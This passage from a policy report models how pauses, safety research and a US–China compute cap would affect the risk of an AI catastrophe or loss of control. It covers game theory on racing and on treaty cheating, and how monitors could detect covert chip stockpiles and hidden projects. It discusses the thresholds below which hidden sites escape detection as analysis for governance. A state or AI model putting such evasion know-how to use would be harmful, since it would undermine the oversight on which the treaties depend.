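Most of the benefit comes from how the lab complies. The ceiling alone guarantees very little, since a hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would add up to a 77% risk. Gan also simulates a lab that slows down only when the hazard reaches the same ceiling and moves the freed compute into safety research. The risk is then 64.5% at the fitted productivity. At half that productivity, with the baseline still at 75%, the risk rises to about 82% because the lab spends many more months just below the ceiling. The lab would also need 25 months of delay, twice what the deadline allows.

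The plan also requires early knowledge to keep working on later systems. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises, the plan works only if research is 1.07 times as productive as in the fit, so it fails at the fitted value. This is a reasonable worry because a method that makes today's models honest may not work on a system that reasons differently. Gan also assumes that outside assessors can measure the hazard and that the lab obeys them.

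A cap that froze the lab's stock of compute would make the plan impossible, because by the end of the full-speed path, capability research uses four times the lab's initial stock. The 8% figure is for a country whose compute keeps growing, so it is not a suitable forecast for a compute treaty.

Safety research can lower the risk even without delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a shift of compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period. Capability research is unchanged, and every system arrives on its original date. Customers receive 11.5% less compute over the takeoff period, and the risk falls to 51% if it started at 75%, or to 14% if it started at 25%. A government could require this shift without a foreign partner, and the effect of a later treaty would then be measured from 51% or 14%.

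### When to slow down, and by how much

Gan takes the distinction between state and step hazard from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also wrote a 2026 working paper on the best time to build superintelligence. According to Gan, a later pause can be worth more than an early one in Bostrom's model because stronger AI makes safety research more productive. Bostrom also lists compute accumulation as one way a pause can backfire.

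To test whether a later pause is better, Gan models a one-year halt that moves compute from capability research to safety. In the main scenario, the best time to halt is at the very start, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period. If half of early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time is a little after month 9, and the halt leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%. So the date makes little difference in this comparison, as long as the halt doesn't come in the last few months.

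This conflicts with *AI 2040*, which puts its long pause in 2035, when AI equals the best human experts. That is close to the end of the takeoff period Gan models, when a halt looks worst. The conflict arises because the danger in Gan's main scenario ends with the takeoff period, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the greatest danger after that, on the way to superintelligence. In Gan's scenario, the danger may end then because AI that people still control can help align its successors. If danger continues after the takeoff period, Gan finds that a late delay is worthwhile, because the added knowledge reduces risk for the whole time that follows. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether the danger will continue before they use the equations to choose a date.

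Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2026 paper covers economic growth and existential risk more broadly. According to Gan, it separates risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with technological progress. If standing still is unsafe, faster development can lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period, as in the useless-research column of the table. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one quantity that moves faster or slower, while Gan also lets a lab shift resources from capability to safety.

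*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a technology that nobody yet knows to be good or bad, whereas the models above treat the danger as known and only the remedy as uncertain. People find out partly by waiting and partly by scaling the technology up, which they can't undo. The firm that controls it is too eager to scale it up, because the firm bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the gain. The firm may also know more than the regulator.

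They prove that the rule with the best worst-case outcome is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology may grow in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the growth path it would choose if it were scaling up the technology itself, using only its own information. If the firm has no extra information, the regulator can't do better than this path. If the firm has bad news and goes more slowly, society does at least as well as it would on this path. Under a technical condition, the speed limit is also the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

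Koh and Sanguanmoo's result identifies a benefit of delay that the hazard equations leave out, though they do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In Gan's model, a year of delay can help by adding safety knowledge and, if compute keeps growing, by shortening the time the lab later spends with dangerous systems. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's, it gives people a chance to learn that a technology is too dangerous and stop while they still can. A forecast based on the hazard equations alone would therefore understate the benefit of a cap that lets governments see warning signs earlier. The theorem also supports a limit that officials revise regularly, as Miotti's international consortium would, over one that stays at 10^24 FLOP for decades. However, it assumes a single regulator that can enforce the cap perfectly, and does not cover two countries that would each have to agree to every revision.

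### Where the numbers come from

Gan discloses the inputs and calls the results a scenario, not an estimate. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% and 40% risks, the three companies and the one year a rival would need to catch up. Gan assumed most of the rest, including how fast compute grows, the square root in the equation for pace, the even split between state and step hazard, and the concentration of three quarters of the hazard in the upper half of the capability range. These choices determine the productivity of safety research. The result that a well-used year greatly lowers the risk is therefore the AI Futures Project's judgment in mathematical form, and it can't count as independent support for the estimates in *AI 2040*.

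Some checks are less reassuring than they appear. When Gan reran the risk-ceiling analysis with baselines of 25%, 10% and 5%, the required productivity stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 because the ceiling fell in proportion to the baseline. Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months changed the direction of only one comparison, but raised the loss to customers over five years from 13% to 43%.

All three are single-author working papers. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the drafts, and reports checking all the output. Their results agree because the papers share the same equations, so the three together are not much stronger evidence than one alone.

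The estimated effect of an agreement depends most on when the danger is assumed to end. In a version with two countries, Gan estimates the risk if both stop capability research for 24 months, continue their safety research and keep to the deal. If the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other, the pause lowers the risk from 80% in a race to 7%. If the other country's AI stays dangerous until its own takeoff period ends, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%.

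## Game theory on whether rivals would keep an agreement

Gan's estimate that a 24-month mutual pause could leave a risk of 7% assumes that both countries keep to the deal. Each would be tempted to cheat, because it could overtake the other by continuing to develop AI in secret. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists look for equilibria, which are outcomes where no player would do better by changing only its own choice. Their work on AI covers races and pauses, but none of the models below includes a cap on training runs.

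### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and several later papers build on this model. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, set by chance, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

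With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability would each win half the time if both chose full safety, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cuts s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of the rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2e), which is 0.5 here. Both teams therefore run a 50% risk of disaster and expect only 0.25 each, although both would prefer that everyone chose full safety.

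The table gives the risk of disaster in other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher μ means skill matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
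| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. When rivals are close, knowing each other's capabilities also adds danger. If all capabilities are known and enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because if it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to lower its own safety and overtake.

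This could be a problem for a compute cap with inspections. The inspectors would show each country how advanced the other's AI was, and equal limits might narrow the gap between them. If the agreement then collapsed, the new race could be more reckless than the old one.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this danger depends on how much luck the race involves. In their model, a better score raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If a small lead greatly improves the odds, states usually take more risk, and openness about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If luck matters more, openness makes the race safer, because neither side gains much from cutting corners and a state that learns it is far behind competes less. In the case they plot, the effect of openness reverses where a lead of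 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

Their historical examples suggest that learning about a rival's capabilities can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Inspections would have exposed the mistake. But when Sputnik publicly showed how advanced the Soviet space program was, the United States sped up its own.

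*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies choose between spending on speed and on safety. With more companies, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster that another company caused, so it might as well try to win.

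Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that when there are few companies, extra resources can make AI safer because the companies can do more safety work. A compute cap on an industry with few companies might therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came. Any safety research done during the delay would reduce that added danger.

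### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Critics of a pause often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. In its model, two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and one that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C.

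Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low. Under the formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, pausing is better whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing overestimate the private benefits of winning, which would make the lower thresholds more realistic.

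A capability gap makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 88% of evenly run races, it prefers to pause whenever the laggard pauses, but the laggard joins only if C is at least 3.6. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* also identified falling behind as a cause of unsafe choices in a laboratory game where players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development.

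These thresholds probably make a pause look easier than it is. They rest on the assumptions that the states decide only once and that pausing removes all risk of catastrophe for the state that wins. Officials may also set C too low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* warns that they might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Even if both governments judge the danger correctly, they may not trust each other to act on it. *Racing to Ruin (2026)* finds that when firms doubt their rivals' rationality, every equilibrium may end in ruin.

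### Gan's agreement game

If trust is missing, monitoring might replace it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how much monitoring two countries would need during a pause and whether they would be willing to pay for it. The game has four steps:

1. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance.
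2. Each country either pauses or secretly continues to develop AI.
3. If one of them cheats, monitors find out at an average rate of m findings per month of cheating.
4. If they find out in time, the honest country chooses whether to restart its own development or keep waiting.

"In time" means within the response window. If the follower cheats, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any delay in the leader's restart. If the leader cheats, Gan simply assumes a 12-month window.

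Before monitoring costs, each country's payoff in the main example is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats. Without monitoring, both would therefore race.

A 32% chance of catching a cheater is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. A caught cheater ends up in the race, with a payoff of 1.0, while an undetected cheater gets 3.2. The average payoff from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the deal. With a window of 12 months, a 32% chance of detection requires 0.032 findings per month. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that wanted protection as well as deterrence would need more monitoring.

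Moving from a race to a mutual pause raises each country's payoff by 1.5. Monitoring that produces m findings per month lowers it by 27 × m, so the most monitoring each country will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Cooperation can hold as long as deterrence requires no more than this. In the example, the limit corresponds to a response window of 6.9 months.

### Why the response window shrinks

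During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap in capability stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Monitors then have less time to find the cheating, so they must detect it at a higher monthly rate to deter it, which costs more. In the main example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would gain enough to justify the cost.

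The table shows how the date changes under other assumptions. In every row except the last, the countries start six months apart in capability and the follower has much less compute.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and monitors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
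| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 60% of control in a race instead of 50% | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the remaining risk by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the risk in the game, which raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

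The period the game covers ends at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. After that, a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking the agreement takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least start an agreement. Letting China's stock of chips catch up with America's to reassure China could therefore make a later pause harder to keep.

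### The payoffs behind the dates

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and concedes that there is no evidence to guide the choice. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4. In the model, the risk of a catastrophic failure or loss of control is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one cheats and 40% if both race. The monitoring cost of 27 is also an assumption.

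If the risk when one country cheats were above 34% and the other values stayed the same, a country would do worse by cheating than by cooperating. The countries would then need no monitoring, as in the more hopeful cases of Roussel and colleagues. A government that feared its own secret project as much as its rival's would have little reason to start one.

The game's risks also differ from those in Gan's simulations, where a race has an 80% risk and a 36-month pause has a 2.3% risk. With Gan's numbers, an honest leader that discovered cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation can hold until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible immediately,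 but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Gan also assumes that a cheater gains a decisive advantage merely by overtaking the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff period first after the scheduled restart. Cheating would therefore be pointless unless the follower could use its temporary lead, for example in a military confrontation.

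Even when cooperation can hold, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to race, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too. The dates are therefore upper limits within an example, not predictions of how long a treaty would last.

### What if the agreement also freezes compute?

Gan doesn't solve the game for a compute freeze, and the proof that the window shrinks requires the follower's research capacity to keep growing. The paper's closest result is for halved growth, which raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months.

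One can infer the effect of a full freeze by setting growth to zero in Gan's equations. The follower then needs about 15 months to catch up, no matter when it starts cheating. This window stays far above the 6.9 months that cooperation requires, so there is no longer a date at which cooperation fails. Even the agreement with doubled monitoring costs, which requires a 13.8-month window, might become possible if the leader's window, assumed to be 12 months, also lengthened. That is plausible because a cheating leader would also have fewer chips.

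The timing of the freeze matters. If the countries paused first and froze their compute stocks only after two years, the stocks would already be 16 times as large. The window would then stay at about 6.6 months, slightly too short for the agreement in the main example.

This inference leaves out several problems. Monitors would have to look for hidden chips as well as hidden training, and the countries would give up the other benefits of more compute. A cheater could also speed up by secretly improving its algorithms, which would shorten the window just as extra chips do. Capping only single training runs would not keep the window from shrinking, because the total stock of chips could keep growing.

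### One country's restraint and two countries' restraint

If one country restrains its companies while the other races, the world can become more dangerous. One version of Gan's ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's risk from 75% to about 65%, but raises the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 97% if a follower is racing. Requiring companies to do their research with older AI models lowers the leader's risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

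Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so the world has two very dangerous AI programs for longer. Under the ceiling, the follower causes a catastrophe in 47% of cases, compared with 13% in a full-speed race.

Other one-sided policies do much better. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and uses its research compute for safety, the global risk falls to 29%, compared with 27% under a mutual pause of the same length. A forecaster who expected the United States to pause for a year anyway should therefore credit the agreement with lowering the risk by only 2 percentage points.

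An agreement allows a longer pause. If the leader pauses alone, the follower catches up after 12 months, whereas a mutual pause of 36 months would lower the global risk to 2.3% if both sides complied. All these figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the one-sided pause leaves a 94% risk, only slightly below the 99% risk of a race.

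The follower in these simulations never reacts to the leader's restraint. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors also slow down when a company credibly commits to caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Gan's figures would overstate the danger of acting first if China responded in either of these ways, but they would be more accurate if China saw American restraint as a chance to overtake.

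### Conflict caused by enforcement

In Gan's game, the only punishment for cheating is that the other country restarts its own program. Real governments might also impose sanctions, or sabotage or bomb a data center. Gan's formula implies that if these harsher penalties lowered a caught cheater's payoff from 1.0 to 0, and nothing else changed, deterrence would need about a third less monitoring and cooperation could hold until about month 30.

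But the response has to be fast. In the main example, monitors need at least 6.9 of the 12 months to find the cheating. Sanctions that took more than about five months to work would leave monitors less time than that, so they could not support the agreement even at the start, even if they hurt a cheater as much as a restart would. Sabotage and air strikes are faster, but they can start a war.

Responses to suspected cheating can also hit an innocent country, but Gan assumes that every finding is true. A simple way to include false alarms is to assume a fixed chance that one ends the pause and starts a race. Each country then expects to gain less from the agreement, which makes cheating more tempting and monitoring less affordable. In the main example, a 10% chance would bring the last possible month forward from 18.9 to about 8, and a chance above roughly 16% would rule out the agreement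 entirely. False alarms would do even more damage if countries responded with a strike instead of restarting the race.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a world where countries hold back AI mainly by threatening to sabotage each other. It rates the risk of war in that world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, but rates both as low under an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are judgments without probabilities, and Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, which favors a halt. The paper also points out that sabotage threats work only if each country can see and reach the other's projects, so security would have to keep out terrorists but not the rival country.

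Rewards are less likely to cause a war. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides have reason to keep the deal without outside enforcement.

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe would not count a war over enforcing a cap. Lifland's estimates cover only misaligned takeover. The sample question at the start of this report, about a US–China cap, counts a catastrophe only if an AI system contributed to it through its own actions or those of its users. A nuclear war that followed a strike on a suspected data center would probably not count.

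Counting the risk of war only under an agreement would also be unfair, because a race can cause war too. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may attack a rival to stop it from getting a powerful new technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement lowers the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 10%, and that the risk of a catastrophic war without it is 3%. If violent enforcement raises the risk of war to 5%, the total risk falls from 23% to 15%, or by about a third. If inspections calm both sides and lower the risk of war to 1%, the total falls to 11%, or by a little over half.

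## Technical evidence on enforcement and on what a cap lets through

Gan's agreement game requires monitors who would detect a cheating country at an average rate of 0.032 times a month, but it doesn't show that real monitors could do this. Whether they could depends on technology. Inspections help if a country secretly exceeds the compute cap, but they hardly help if every country obeys it and dangerous AI arrives anyway because better methods get more out of the permitted compute.

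### Why compute can be watched

Anyone who wants many AI chips depends on very few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore register every new AI chip and follow it to a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today or in the next few years. If tracking broke down, the parties could stop production.

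Chips that companies sold before the treaty are harder to account for. Large sites can be detected by their electricity use and heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, and its cooling plant is much larger than an ordinary building of that size would need. But power use alone does not identify an AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and smelters, chip plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The United States has at least 137 such cryptocurrency mines.

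### Layers of verification

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, does not depend on any one method. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site. All but the smallest clusters would then move into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. The inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later take over some of their work.

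*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds cameras, suppliers' records and a check on whether a company's stated use of compute is plausible. For example, a large AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would deserve a closer look. The table sorts the main layers of verification by how ready they are.

| Layer | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
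| Chip register | Follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site | Feasible with today's supply chain, but governments would have to set it up |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Check how declared chips are used | Feasible now, but intrusive |
| Mechanisms on or beside the chip | Check use with less access to secrets | Need development and installation |
| Satellites and power records | Find large undeclared sites | In use; unreliable for small sites |
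| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Find what the other layers miss | In use; success rate unknown |

Estimates of how long the missing parts would take rest on judgment. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with a serious effort, parties could verify rules for data centers within a few years. One scheme would need purpose-built hardware in the data centers and a shared data center that both sides trust to run confidential checks. A year later, in July 2026, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research problems, reported that work was only partly under way on equipment that would limit existing data centers to running finished models.

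Chip location checks are also unfinished. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that the US government require foreign buyers to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, a requirement that would encourage manufacturers to build in location checks. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparation affects a forecast because an agreement signed before the equipment exists would begin with intrusive or weak verification methods.

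Testing models directly can't yet replace counting chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification reports that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A slowdown might let evaluators catch up.

Treaty proposals focus more on chips that governments know about than on those they don't. Two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include no method for finding hidden sites. Their comparison does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

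### How small a site inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten mainly find that detection becomes the weakest part of enforcement as violations require less compute. In one study they use, a program that searched satellite images identified every data center in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. The 10 MW threshold is uncertain because it is based on one study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centers in the study. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

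The table combines their judgments with the time a site of each size would need for a forbidden run. The times assume the chips work at peak speed, so real runs would probably take at least twice as long.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Chance of detection from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High, but not certain | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | High unless the owner hides the site | 28 hours | 3 years |
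| 1,000 | Much lower | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Very low | 4 months | 317 years |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to police from outside than a cap of 10^24, because exceeding it in a reasonable time takes a site large enough that satellites can usually find it. Even a small site could exceed the lower cap within weeks, so MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP depends on finding nearly all the chips when the treaty begins and tracking every chip after that. For the same reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than data centers.

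A breach of the cap by one training run above 10^24 FLOP would add little danger by itself, since companies trained models above that level years ago. To forecast catastrophe, one needs to estimate the chance that a covert project gets far beyond the frontier, which depends on how many chips the project has and how long it keeps them.

### Chips that have already gone missing

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Many of the others belong to smaller companies that a government could identify, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That million is an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a crude one, since nobody suggests that a single owner has them all.

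American export controls on chips for China give a better idea of how people smuggle chips past a government that is trying to track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

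Epoch estimated the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing. Epoch adjusted this figure down, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000.

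The share of smuggling that is detected is the biggest unknown on the export side. Epoch uses a median of 25%, with a range of 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote. These are estimates based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), not measurements of chip smuggling.

Other estimates are of similar size. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Their similarity is not independent confirmation, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch adapted CNAS's method for the resale side of its own estimate.

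Public records alone reveal very little of the illicit chip trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year. It also found 50 suspicious shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

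The number of chips smuggled into China is a poor guide to how many would be hidden under a treaty. Ordinary businesses hold many of the smuggled chips and might declare them if China joined a cap. Selling them inside China is legal today, whereas under a treaty the Chinese government would have to help look for them. But private traders do most of the smuggling, and a government running a secret project could put far more effort into it.

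### How soon anyone would notice

Inspections don't help if they uncover a secret project only after it has succeeded. War on the Rocks discusses whether verification would detect violations soon enough to be useful, and the evidence is thinnest on this question. There seems to be no published estimate of how long a covert AI project would remain undetected.

The smuggling cases suggest that large quantities of servers can move quickly and that investigations are slow. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department blocked shipments to the buyer long before the indictment made the allegations public. So governments may know of a violation well before the public does, but they may need time to be sure enough to act.

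Converting Epoch's 25% into a monthly detection rate requires assuming a period. If a quarter of violations were detected within a year, the rate would be −ln(0.75)/12, or 0.024 a month, which is somewhat too low to deter cheating in Gan's example. If it took two years to detect a quarter, the rate would be 0.012 a month. Both figures are only a starting point because they treat a covert project like a batch of smuggled chips.

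Several methods together should do better. Three independent methods, each with a 25% chance of success in a year, would find the project 58% of the time, which corresponds to a rate of 0.072 a month. But if a well-guarded site that escapes one method usually escapes the other two, the combined chance stays close to 25%. A forecaster who multiplies the methods' failure rates together will therefore probably be too optimistic.

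### The odds of a covert project

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate, as a reader quotes it in the discussion of the *Plan A* research list, assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both countries act competently. The world stock was smaller at the end of 2025, about 22 million H100-equivalents by Epoch's figures, and the same percentages of it would be 22,000 to 310,000.

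Having so little compute would slow the project down. The AI Futures Project guesses that with a tenth of the research compute, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same factor applied to another tenfold cut, an explosion with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 times as long, or between 12 and 64 times, so one that would otherwise take a year would take 36 years. Under Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute, it would take only ten years, which is about as long as Plan A delays superintelligence.

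In the branch of *AI 2040* where China tries this, AI Futures Project puts the chance that the project both stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at less than 10%. Because this estimate combines two probabilities, it doesn't show how good the inspectors are. A 90% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of being fast enough would give 9%, and so would 30% and 30%. The branch gives the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median estimate for what China could divert. With three times as many chips, the project would move a little over twice as fast by the same rule.

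One commenter objects that China could benefit from a secret project even if it never wins, because the deal would slow the United States in the meantime. This doesn't change the project's odds of success, but it weakens the scenario's conclusion that the attempt would not be worth making. The chance of an attempt matters too, because discovering even a hopeless project might end the agreement.

Another commenter pointed out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run well over a million minds if software were as efficient as the human brain, which the commenter estimates runs at one petaFLOP per second. A member of the Plan A team replied that this is a reason to favor the plan's limits on algorithms, since algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. The commenter then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. Secrecy and a shortage of compute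 would make that harder, but neither rules it out.

The AI Futures Project says that it is substantially uncertain about covert projects and that members of its team had different intuitions. The 10% estimate is also for a world in which legal compute keeps growing. If the stock of chips were frozen, the hidden share of compute would not shrink over time, and a covert project could overtake the legal frontier at a lower level of capability. However, the AI Futures Project thinks limits on compute would be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on algorithms. No one appears to have estimated the chance of a successful covert project under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and it could be higher or lower than 10%.

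A secret project's chance of winning is also an imperfect guide to the chance of catastrophe, because the project could lose control of its AI without winning. If AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability than a country needs for a decisive advantage, disaster could be more likely than victory.

### How fast a fixed cap loses its force

A cap can fail in the second way even if everyone complies, because training methods improve. If methods become r times as efficient each year, then after t years a run of fixed size can achieve what would have taken r^t times as much compute at the start. The cap therefore becomes ten times weaker in effect after ln(10)/ln(r) years, which is about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year and about 1.3 years if it grows sixfold.

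The threefold rate comes from the 2025 text of the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues give no rate in the main text of the version published in 2026, but they expect models trained at the limit when the treaty starts to be more capable than today's models of that size, "potentially much more". The AI Futures Project wrote in July 2026 that most of its uncertainty about the effect of compute limits came from uncertainty about the current rate of software progress. AI companies know their own rates best but rarely publish them. A sixfold rate is useful for checking what faster progress would do, but it is not a consensus upper limit.

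Both rates describe a world without a cap, and progress would probably slow if researchers could no longer run large experiments. One commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040* that AI Futures Project opened estimates, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The table shows how much depends on that share. It measures progress on a logarithmic scale, so losing half of threefold annual progress leaves a factor of √3, or about 1.7 a year.

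| Share of progress that the cap prevents | Years to lose a factor of 10, at 3× a year | Years to lose a factor of 1,000, at 3× | Years to lose a factor of 10, at 6× a year | Years to lose a factor of 1,000, at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Half | 4.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
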